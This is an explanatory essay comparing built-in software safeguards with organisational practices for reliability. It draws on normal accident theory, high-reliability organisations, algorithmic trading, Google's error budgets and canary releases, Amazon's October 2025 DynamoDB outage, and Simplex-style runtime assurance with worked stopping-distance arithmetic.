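# Building reliability into automated systems or wrapping it around them with people and procedures

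## What are the two designs, and where does the question come from?

An automated system can contain its own protection against failure, or the people who run it can supply that protection from outside. For example, a trading firm may use an order router, a program that splits a large order for shares into small ones and sends them to the exchanges. If a fault makes the router lose $10,000 a second, a loss limit of $100,000 written into the software will stop it after ten seconds. Without that limit, a trader has to notice the losses, work out that the router is the cause and switch it off. If this takes five minutes, the firm loses $3 million. However, a trader can also stop the router for a reason that nobody had in mind when they set the limit, such as a pattern of orders that looks wrong while the router is still making money.

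Control logic is the part of the software that decides what the system does next. A built-in safeguard is a protection that software carries out without waiting for a person. An organisational wrapper is the people, procedures and culture that an organisation puts around the system to keep it safe. Trading firms generally have both built-in safeguards and an organisational wrapper, and the law leaves the mixture largely to them. MiFID II, the European Union's rulebook for financial markets, requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls", but Min and Borch (2022) point out in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that it does not specify which controls are suitable.

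The choice between these designs is older than algorithmic trading and goes back to a 1980s debate over whether any organisation can run dangerous technology safely for long. The debate was mostly about nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic side. Engineers know that parts fail, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two or more failures, perhaps small ones, will occasionally combine in a way that no designer or training course foresaw and get past all these protections. He called the result a normal accident. Such accidents may be very rare; "normal" means that they arise from the structure of the system, whatever its operators do.

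Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is complex interactions, which are sequences of events that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Operators can usually cope with one of these, because loose coupling gives them time to work out what is going on, and with simple interactions they know what to do even in a hurry. They struggle when a system has both properties, because they have to act before they understand what is happening.

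Perrow's model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells it. In the early hours of 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Automatic safety systems started the emergency pumps, but somebody had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the core went on giving off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened automatically to let off steam, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took about 13 seconds. A third of the water in the core escaped while the operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, guessed at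 the cause. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

The relief valve was itself a safeguard. Perrow's strongest argument against built-in protection is that each safety device adds a part that can fail or interact with the others, and that it may make people overconfident. He says tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

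Perrow did not expect organisations to make up for the dangers in a system's design. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise his view in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, central control coordinates everyone's actions and local control lets operators decide quickly, but an organisation has to give up some of one to get the other. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Perrow granted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that regulation, design, training and mindfulness all help, but still concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist.

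### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organisations that one would expect to have disasters but that had not had them. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists the three organisations with which the work began in the mid-1980s: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents eventually became known as high-reliability organisations, or HROs.

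The carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young crew that turns over almost completely every forty months or so, on a ship where nobody knows every task. The Navy is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing a danger. A sailor who is wrong faces no penalty, and one who is right is often congratulated publicly.

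Checking was just as thorough. The cables that catch a landing aircraft run to four engines, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming plane. As many as a dozen people listened in on the settings. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Almost none of this protection came from machines. It is harder to say how much the cross-checks contributed, because the Navy did not document errors that people caught and corrected.

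Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) explains the principles largely through a case in which people fell short of them. In May 2000 a crew at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres. The fire escaped and did $1 billion in damage.

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat any small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. Four other planned fires nearby had escaped in the two weeks before, and the burn went ahead.
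- Reluctance to simplify: people distrust a tidy summary of a messy situation. The leader of the burn scored its difficulty on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online, and a demanding job came out as low to moderate.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers attend to what is happening on the front line. The dispatch office would not release a fresh crew until the fire had officially escaped, when the whole reason for wanting the crew was to keep it from escaping.
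- Commitment to resilience: the organisation keeps the capacity to recover from errors that it did not prevent. The few firefighters left on the mountain had worked for close to thirty hours by the time relief came.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. At three in the morning a dispatcher put off a request from the man at the fire until a supervisor came in at seven.

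Weick and Sutcliffe say that an HRO still makes errors, but that "errors don't disable it". Even this claim needs some caution. Roberts concedes that researchers have never agreed on a definition, that they mostly pick organisations they already believe to be reliable, and that the original studies covered only parts of larger bodies (flight operations, say, and not the rest of the ship). Such research can show what reliable organisations have in common, but not that another organisation would become reliable by copying them. Min and Borch add that most of the admired cases are public bodies, often monopolies, with no competitor pressing them to cut corners.

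The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other using the safety record of US nuclear weapons. He expected the HRO school to explain why none had ever gone off by accident. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that Sagan instead found a long series of close calls and reluctantly sided with Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Others think the theories describe different periods. Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident can be inevitable in the long run but still lie far beyond the system's working life. On this view, the HRO school explains the periods when the system runs safely, and Perrow's theory applies once practice has slowly drifted from written procedure and a sudden emergency demands close coordination again.

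### Three places for a safeguard

Both theories were developed before software made most of the decisions. Asking exactly where a protection sits helps in applying them to a system like the order router.

The protection can be part of the control logic, so that the code that picks the router's next order first checks the running loss and sends nothing if the loss is over the limit. It can also be a guard, a separate and simpler piece of software that can block or replace the main system's actions. Here the guard would be a small program between the router and the exchange. It would keep its own count of the losses, because a bug in the router might corrupt the router's count. Or the protection can come from people and procedures, through the trader at the screen, the written rule for when to stop trading, and practice drills. Protections in the control logic and in a guard are built in, while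 people and procedures are the wrapper.

Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy warships, has controls in or near each place. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew programs the computer in advance with settings known as doctrine, and in the most automatic mode the computer then selects a target and fires without further approval. A key can also disable the weapons in hardware. While it is on red, no voltage reaches them, so the computer cannot fire them. When Scharre watched a crew in a simulator, an officer turned the key to green for a single shot and then straight back to red. The key does not quite fit the scheme, because it overrides the computer from outside, as a guard would, but a person has to turn it.

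People designed all of these safeguards. Somebody chose the $100,000 figure, programmed the check and decided how to test it, and may have done any of this badly. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, criticises both normal accident theory and HRO theory for neglecting this stage, in which armed forces often hand software development to contractors and the eventual users have little say. So a built-in safeguard also depends on an organisation's earlier work. Its designers decide in advance what counts as trouble and what to do about it, whereas people working around the system can judge during the trouble, if they have time.

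### Scharre's argument and the "organizational wrapper"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from the question of whether people have time to intervene. In the 2016 report, he reasoned that the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. With a person "in the loop", the system stops after each task and waits for approval. A person "on the loop" watches and can step in after some delay. With the person "out of the loop", the system carries on until it finishes or someone discovers the result.

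*Army of None* turns this into an argument about HROs. Scharre accepts that they work, and credits the Navy's Aegis and submarine crews with very low accident rates in peacetime. But their success depends on conditions that a fully autonomous weapon in war would probably lack. Crews learn from daily experience. For example, when an Aegis ship arrives in a new area, it runs for a while with its weapons disabled so that the sailors can see how the computer responds to local traffic. No one can rehearse a war this way. An ordinary HRO also has no enemy, whereas in war an opponent who finds a weakness in an autonomous weapon can keep exploiting it until a human notices.

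The last condition is the people themselves. They can pause, doubt and improvise, which adds slack to a system and loosens its coupling. In fully autonomous operation, people design, test and start the machine, but while it runs, Scharre writes, "the machine is on its own". Safety would therefore require "high-reliability fully autonomous complex machines", for which there is no precedent. Such a machine would have to be predictable to its user but not to the enemy, and default to safe behaviour when something in it failed. Scharre doubts that smarter software would be enough, because each added capability also makes the machine harder to understand.

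Min and Borch, then both at Copenhagen Business School, discuss this passage in a study of algorithmic trading. They draw on 189 interviews in and around the industry and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm that had deliberately adopted HRO principles. They read Scharre as calling for a full integration of reliability into the algorithms, "rather than having HRO principles implemented as an organizational wrapper around them", a phrase that gives the contrast its name. They accept much of this argument. Even at Tyler Capital, staff once took almost half an hour to use the kill switch, which stops a system and withdraws its pending orders, and in 2012 Knight Capital, a large US firm, was ruined in 45 minutes. They conclude that HRO practice in such markets may need "comprehensive automated backing". But they hold that a properly committed organisation can still keep incidents from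 growing if its responses match the speed of the algorithms, which they think probably requires both automatic responses and fast human ones.

"Call" seems a little strong for what Scharre wrote. In the book, the passage is a reason to doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be safe, and the 2016 report prefers to combine people and machines wherever possible. The two positions are closer than the quotation suggests, and they differ largely because they concern different kinds of system. No one can stop a weapon that is out of contact, whereas a trading firm's staff can still step in when an algorithm goes wrong, but only slowly. Automated backing is a more obvious remedy for slow human intervention than for its absence.

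Nathan Wood objects to how critics of autonomous weapons frame the problem. Wood argues that a full assessment of any weapon has to consider the institutions and operations it is embedded in, not just the machine. This argument has some merit even for a weapon that is out of contact, since commanders still decide where and when to launch it, though they cannot intervene afterwards.

Other researchers have asked whether the habits of an HRO could be built into the software. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has made proposals of this kind, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through software tools with little supervision. The paper suggests that an organisational principle can be built into one or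 more components of such a system, and that it counts as constructive if it raises average performance over a set of tasks above what a baseline principle achieves. This looks like a weak test for the habits of an HRO, because they are meant to prevent rare disasters, which hardly affect an average unless the measure of performance gives them a very large weight.

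## Can the habits of a high-reliability organisation be written into software?

Some of these habits can be written into software, at least in part. Software can watch and check without tiring, and once somebody has turned a lesson into a rule, it applies the rule every time. It has been much worse at diagnosing unfamiliar problems and finding ways round them.

The proposal to build these habits into software comes from Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He points out that a human organisation deploys every AI system, so the people and the software together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. His note is short and reports no experiments. In a set of undated slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he gives some of the mathematics and grades the AI methods of the time.

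### The five principles as code

To implement preoccupation with failure, a program would constantly compare what happens with what it predicted. Dietterich scores the surprise of each new observation as −log P(o′ | o, a), where o is the last observation, a is the action the system has just taken, and P(o′ | o, a) is the probability the system's model gave to the new observation o′. If the order router's model gave the new observation a one-in-two chance, the score (with natural logarithms) is 0.7. If it gave a one-in-a-million chance, the score is 13.8, which would trigger an alarm if the threshold were, say, 10.

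Near misses are harder for software to detect, because nothing bad has happened. Dietterich defines a near miss as an episode in which a small change to an earlier state or action would have led to a far worse result. To find one, a program needs a causal model that can replay the episode with that change, and a measure of how bad each outcome is. Even then, it would lack the attitude behind the habit. An anomaly score stays low during a long run without failures, while people in an HRO treat such a run as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

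To reproduce an organisation's reluctance to simplify, Dietterich suggests building a system from several different models, so that one model's error is unlikely to decide the outcome. Software can also weigh rival explanations. The slides describe a method for finding broken sensors in a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in East and West Africa. When a temperature reading and a humidity reading are inconsistent, either sensor could be at fault. The method also compares each sensor's readings with its own recent readings and with those from neighbouring stations, then computes which combination of working and broken sensors best explains the results of all these comparisons. If the temperature series looks normal on its own, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

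This works because the designers could list the possible explanations beforehand. A bank's software can flag a card payment as far larger than the customer's usual ones. But the customer may be buying furniture for a house they just bought, an explanation nobody included in the model.

Sensitivity to operations is the easiest habit to write into software. Engineers have long had methods, such as the Kalman filter, that estimate a system's state and correct the estimate with each observation. Making sure the crew also understands that state is much harder. One of Dietterich's examples is the collision of the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer, whose crew thought that one slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one.

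Software written with a commitment to resilience would make new plans as events unfold, and would choose cautiously in case its model is wrong. One cautious rule is to judge an action by its worst outcomes and ignore its average. Suppose a risky trading strategy gains $1,000 on 95 days in 100 and loses $10,000 on the other five, while a steady one gains $300 every day. The risky strategy has the better average ($450 a day), but it loses $10,000 a day over its worst 5% of days, so software following the rule would pick the steady one. This limits the damage from an error, but it does not provide the improvised repair that staff in a high-reliability organisation practise.

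To practise deference to expertise, the software would model what it and each operator do well, and pass each problem to whichever is best suited to it. The routing is easy to program, but the software's model of its own competence comes from the same developers and data as the rest of the software, and may have the same gaps.

Dietterich's grades, from A (mature methods) down to F, were as follows.

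| Habit | AI system alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising solutions | F | D |

The grades predate today's language models, so the low ones may no longer hold. The difference between the columns is still interesting because adding people made awareness and detection worse, mainly because of poor interfaces and communication, but made improvisation slightly better.

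### Power to halt, and where not to deploy

Dietterich also wants the software to monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention, hubris and similar faults. It would be able to halt operations when it detected them, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop the machines.

A program can detect signs of some of these faults, such as an alarm that nobody has acknowledged for ten minutes. Hubris is harder to detect, because a confident team that is right looks much like one that is wrong. Dietterich offers no method for telling them apart and does not discuss who could overrule a mistaken halt. Halting also helps only where stopping is safe, as it often is for a trading algorithm but rarely is for an aircraft in flight.

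Another of his recommendations concerns the surrounding organisation rather than the code: nobody should deploy AI where that organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, South Wales Police's system correctly matched 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were false. It averaged 179 alarms per event, about 16 of them correct. The share of passers-by wrongly flagged is a different figure, and much smaller in a large crowd.

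Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this if officers checked every alarm, looked for patterns in the errors and maintained the warrant list and library photographs, though he says he does not know what procedures South Wales used. He also considers a proposal to add face recognition to US police body cameras, but an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm. The software could be identical in both settings, so testing only the software would not show which use is acceptable.

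### The frame problem

Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2019), in *High Reliability in Digital Organizing*, raise a more basic objection. HRO researchers use the term "collective mindfulness" for the shared alertness that the five principles are meant to produce. Salovaara and colleagues call algorithms "mindless" because algorithms cannot reliably detect or act on events that nobody designed them to handle. They call this the frame problem, a term from 1960s AI research, where it referred to the narrower puzzle of how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Developers can widen the frame by adding rules, but some events will always fall outside it. They argue that machine learning does not remove this limit, because the training data and the goal then set the frame. They wrote this before large language models, which may weaken the argument.

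People have a milder form of the same problem. Experts become entrenched, follow the standard procedure and dismiss information that does not fit. In principle, the right cue or colleague can make them reconsider, but people lack speed and capacity.

The objection is too strong if taken literally, because an anomaly score can flag an event that nobody foresaw, as long as the event disturbs something the system measures. The frame problem matters more in the next two steps, deciding what the event means and what to do about it. Dietterich also gave these steps his lowest grades.

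### How F-Secure divides the work

Salovaara and colleagues did not conclude that automated operations have to be unreliable. They studied F-Secure, a Helsinki company of about 950 people that protects computers against malicious software, or malware. Its products act on more than a million threats a day, far too many for people to check. Malware writers search for gaps in the detection rules, so F-Secure faces the frame problem daily. The researchers held fifteen interviews, collected records of difficult cases and sat beside two analysts for half a day each. They describe three layers of work.

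The core of F-Secure's system is entirely digital. An engine on customers' computers blocks or removes whatever matches its rules. F-Secure also includes another firm's scanning engine as a second check on the same material.

An improvement layer surrounds the core. In this layer, analysts look for the core's mistakes and rewrite its rules, which customers' computers download several times a day. Software does much of the checking here too. It tests new rules before they take effect and e-mails analysts when the logs look abnormal. Analysts can also publish a rule in "soft mode", in which it reports what it finds but blocks nothing, but they have to interpret the results themselves. One analyst explained that a sudden spike in a new detection usually means either a massive infection or a false alarm.

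The outermost layer, anticipation, exists because analysts who only repair known faults also become entrenched. Its staff look for threats that no customer has reported by following blogs and Twitter, setting up vulnerable servers to attract attacks, and exchanging samples with competitors.

At F-Secure, hard cases move up through increasingly expert teams. The front-line team has one or two hours to solve a problem before passing it on. F-Secure escalates to relieve the time pressure and get a more reliable decision, whereas many organisations do it to get a quick one. For example, when attackers exploited a hole in Flash player that Adobe had not yet fixed, an analyst asked the response team to block one malicious file. The analyst knew this would work only until the attackers changed the file, and wanted to gain time for a better rule.

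Once F-Secure's experts have solved a case, they write the solution into the engine. When the researchers asked how the front-line response unit learned from the experts' solutions, an analyst answered, "They don't learn. I mean they don't need to." Aircraft carriers don't have this advantage, because every new crew has to be taught each lesson again. Salovaara and colleagues generalise this into a division of labour in which software can help gather information at any layer, but people have to make the changes to the core.

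The study is good evidence that coded and human habits can work together, but weaker evidence that the layering makes F-Secure reliable. It covers one company, whose managers helped choose the interviewees. The company did not share performance figures, although the testing firm AV-Test rated its protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s. F-Secure can also survive mistakes that a carrier cannot. When a faulty detection raised false alarms for 70 or 80 users, an analyst considered that a lot, but the company could correct the rule and send it out again.

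The arrangement may also have a hidden drawback. Brian Butler and Peter Gray (2006) distinguished reliability that comes from routines, in which people or machines do the same thing the same way each time, from reliability that comes from mindfulness, in which people notice that the situation has changed and adapt. A habit in code gives the routine kind. *Flexibility vs. Structure*, an earlier paper on F-Secure by Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, reports Butler and Gray's ironic observation that dependable IT encourages people to work by routine, while undependable IT makes them consult several sources and question their data. If this is right, a good built-in safeguard can weaken the human and procedural safeguards around it. A front-line unit that does not need to learn is well placed to handle familiar malware but perhaps less able to recognise new kinds.

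### Error budgets and staged releases

Cloud computing is a larger test because the big cloud companies have spent about two decades turning reliable habits into rules. Google is the best-documented case, and its engineers describe their methods in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016).

Google's developers earn credit for releasing features quickly, and its reliability engineers for keeping services running, so the two groups disagree about how much risk to take. Google settles the disagreement with an error budget, which is the amount of failure it allows a service. Managers set a target, such as 99.9% availability, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. Over thirty days, that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up. If a service receives a million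 requests in four weeks, the same target allows 1,000 failures.

The rule for using an error budget can be simple. In Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases, except for security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem and commit to at least one top-priority repair. Halting releases makes sense because, by Thurgood's figure, changes to the software cause roughly 70% of outages.

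Two HRO habits are recognisable here, learning from failure and stopping the work, although software only takes the measurements and people still decide when to stop. Under an escalation policy that Google Cloud describes, automated alerts warn the reliability engineers that a target is at risk. The engineers then decide whether to call in the developers, and they block releases if the budget runs out before anyone has found the cause. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, acknowledges that the scheme relies on this team having the authority to stop a launch. Google Cloud (2018) also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

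Error budgets depart from HRO practice by tolerating small failures. A carrier crew treats any small lapse as a possible symptom of something worse, whereas a Google team with budget left can keep releasing software. *Embracing Risk* describes exceeding the reliability target by much as a waste, since the effort could have gone into new features. That is reasonable when the failure is a web page that does not load. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Google's reliability engineers concede that error budgets do not suit losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data, where the budget is zero.

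The staged release is closer to the original habit. Hilton (2017) explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google has seen so many outages begin with a release that it now assumes every new release may contain bugs. Engineers therefore first send a small share of the traffic to the new version, called the canary, and leave the rest on the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20% of its requests. Releasing it everywhere at once would make 20% of all requests fail, compared with 1% if it received only 5% of the traffic. With a 99.9% target and steady traffic, the full release would use up a thirty-day error budget in 3.6 hours, and the staged one in three days.

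Engineers have to compare the canary directly with the old version, because a fault in the canary barely shows in the overall figures. If the canary's error rate is much higher, the release software can pause the release and go back to the old version, or call a person. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared service at Google that analyses such releases automatically.

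People still have to decide what to compare and how big a difference matters. Limits that are too loose let bad releases pass, while limits that are too strict fail good ones, and operators may then start to ignore the test or switch it off. A trial at a quiet hour will also miss a defect that appears only under heavy load. A staged release can therefore catch unpredicted bugs, but only if they affect one of the chosen metrics during the trial.

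A significant outage at Google in 2021 involved a habit that engineers had only partly written into software. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any internal service that used less than its share. It received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it notified nobody. The reduction then took effect and caused the outage. According to the USENIX article, engineers had put a lot of care into the quota calculation and much less into the usage figures that fed it.

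### Amazon's outage of October 2025

In the Google incident, people had weeks to intervene but did not know that they should. On the night of 19 October 2025, people at AWS knew within minutes that something was badly wrong. The account below is Amazon's own, from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many of Amazon's other cloud services depend. Programs find it through DNS, which turns names into the numerical addresses of servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they change whenever Amazon adds capacity or hardware fails, so software has to maintain them. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan for which servers each name should point to, and a second program, the Enactor, applies the plans. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres so that the system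 will keep working if any one copy fails. The system broke down in Amazon's northern Virginia region.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which it was, and started to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
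4. The second Enactor had finished by then and began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and so removed every address behind the name.
5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any further plan.

The check, the spare copies and the clean-up were all reasonable precautions. The accident could not have happened in this form without a second Enactor. This fits Perrow's complaint that safety devices add parts that can interact, although the accident doesn't show how many outages the spare copies had prevented.

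Programs lost their connection to DynamoDB at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to the DNS records in 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 am. Connections returned over the next 15 minutes. The outage lasted 172 minutes, which is four months' allowed downtime for a service with a 99.9% availability target.

The repair exposed another problem. EC2, Amazon's service for renting out virtual servers, uses a program that must regularly renew a "lease" with each physical machine before it can place new customers there. Leases ran out while the database was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, and the program stopped making progress. Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting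 selected machines that ran the program, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 am all the leases were in place.

Later that morning a built-in safeguard made matters worse. Amazon's load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, run health checks and drop any server that fails. New servers were entering service before they had received their network settings, so many alternately failed and passed the checks although nothing was wrong with them. The extra work slowed the checking system and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched the failover off, which ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm, when EC2 had recovered.

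A smaller fault from the same night illustrates the frame problem. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass the account data system if that system did not respond, but had not allowed for it responding with invalid data. When this happened during the outage, the site locked out legitimate customers.

Afterwards Amazon drew on its staff's improvised work that night to plan new built-in safeguards, much as F-Secure draws on solved cases. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove and to test the lease program's recovery. The account covers only one failure, so it does not show that people are generally better than automation at recovery. Amazon had also designed the same automation to recover from many kinds of fault without human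 help.

Google is now trying to hand some of this repair work to software as well. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE*, from May 2026, describes a system that continually reviews past incidents and gives AI agents the lessons, labelled with the risks to consider before attempting a repair. Such a record should help most when a new failure resembles an old one, but Amazon's engineers had no earlier recovery to copy when the lease program collapsed.

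## How do built-in safeguards work, and how do they fail?

Most built-in safeguards are one of four types: limits and interlocks, checks that compare a system's output with its input, guards that hand control to a simpler system, and votes among redundant versions. Each measures something, compares the measurement with a rule and acts on the result, and any of these steps can go wrong. In Amazon's outage, the software had a sound rule, never to replace a newer plan with an older one, but applied it to outdated information.

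### Limits and interlocks

A hard limit is a bound that the software enforces on some quantity, whatever the rest of the program calculates. When a command exceeds the limit, the software can reject it or clamp it, which means reducing it to the largest value allowed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula max(−1, min(1, u)), which turns a command u of 3 into 1 and leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged. Clamping suits a rudder, which should turn as far as it safely can, but it suits share orders less well. If a firm that never trades more than 1,000 shares at once receives an order for a million, the order is probably a mistake, and clamping it to 1,000 shares would still be wrong.

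A limit restricts only the quantity it measures. Suppose the order router may not send any order for more than 1,000 shares. A fault that makes it repeat itself could send 10,000 orders of 1,000 shares each without breaking the limit, so the firm also needs a limit on the total per minute. Limits must also be checked often enough. If the router is losing $10,000 a second and the software compares the loss with the $100,000 limit only once a minute, the loss can reach $600,000 before anything stops it. Exchanges also apply limits to whole markets through circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast.

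An interlock keeps two states from occurring together. A lift, for example, has an interlock that stops the doors from opening while it moves, and another that stops it from moving while the doors are open. Neither needs to predict anything, which is much of their appeal, but both depend on a sensor. A door sensor stuck at "open" keeps the lift still, while one stuck at "closed" means the lift can move with its doors open. Because a lift is safe when it stands still, a good designer arranges the sensor so that a broken wire reads as "open".

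### Comparing what leaves with what entered

Some systems must keep a quantity conserved. If a customer orders 10,000 shares, the router can divide the order in any way, but the pieces must never add up to more than 10,000. A guard can enforce this without knowing how the router chooses exchanges. It records each customer order on arrival and requires every outgoing order to carry the number of the customer order it belongs to. If the router has sent out orders for 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000 shares and then tries to send another 500, the guard blocks the new order because the total would be 10,500. If an exchange cancels one of the 3,000-share orders before any of it trades, the guard subtracts it from the total and the router may send those shares elsewhere. Knight Capital, the firm ruined in 45 minutes in 2012, had no guard comparing the orders it sent out with its customers' orders.

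The method works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A program that sorts a list may be long and complicated, but a few lines of code can confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the items that went in. The check needs both conditions because a faulty program that returned an empty list would pass a check for order alone.

However, an order can balance and still be wrong. If the customer types an extra zero, the guard counts 100,000 shares in and 100,000 out, and lets the order through. It will also let through orders from a router that sends the right number of shares at a terrible price. Late messages cause the opposite error. If news of a cancellation takes a second to arrive, the guard will block a legitimate replacement order in the meantime. The guard also has to keep its own record of what came in, for the same reason it needs its own count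 of the losses. Many tasks, such as summarising a document, have no total that has to balance.

### Handing control to something simpler

Blocking an order leaves a trading firm reasonably safe, at least for a while, but an aircraft isn't safe just because a guard has blocked a command, since something still has to fly it. In such cases the guard needs a fallback, a reduced and supposedly safe behaviour that the system adopts when something is wrong.

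The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a general design for this, called the Simplex architecture, and gave an early account of it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the design's three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and may be as complex as its developers like. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. A decision module chooses between them. Course slides from the University of Illinois illustrate the idea with power steering. Power assistance makes steering easier, but the car keeps a mechanical connection so that the driver can still steer if the power fails. Runtime assurance is the broader name for methods that check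 a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. It is too late once the system has broken a safety rule, and it may be too late well before that. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines two sets of states. Admissible states break no safety rule or operating limit. Recoverable states are a smaller set within these. If the simple controller takes over in a recoverable state, every later state will also be recoverable. The car near the wall is in a state that is admissible but not recoverable.

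The switching rule follows from this definition. Before each command takes effect, the decision module computes every state the system could reach by the next check. The command goes through only if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same test as working out what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one ran from then on.

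The proof of safety begins with the system in a recoverable state. At every check, the simple controller takes over unless the next state is certain to be recoverable. By definition, the simple controller keeps a recoverable system recoverable, so the system always stays recoverable. The proof holds for any complex controller, even a neural network that nobody understands. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the verification when they change that controller.

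### A stopping-distance example

Consider a car that is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². If v is the speed, a the braking and t the delay before the brakes act, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

to stop. The second term is 400/10 = 40 m. With a delay of half a second, which is plausible for an automatic guard, the car covers another 10 m before it begins to brake, so it needs 50 m. A person who takes two seconds to notice and react covers 40 m in that time and needs 80 m.

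The car is in a recoverable state for the guard as long as the obstacle is at least 50 m away. But the guard should take over a little earlier, because the complex controller could speed up before the next check. Suppose the guard checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers another 2.0 m before the next check and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 51.4 m to stop, so the guard has to take over when the obstacle is about 53.4 m away.

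If the obstacle first comes into view at 60 m, the guard stops the vehicle with room to spare. A driver with a two-second delay would have only 20 m left for braking and would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Training and a good safety culture can prevent a collision like this only if they shorten the delay or give the driver an earlier warning.

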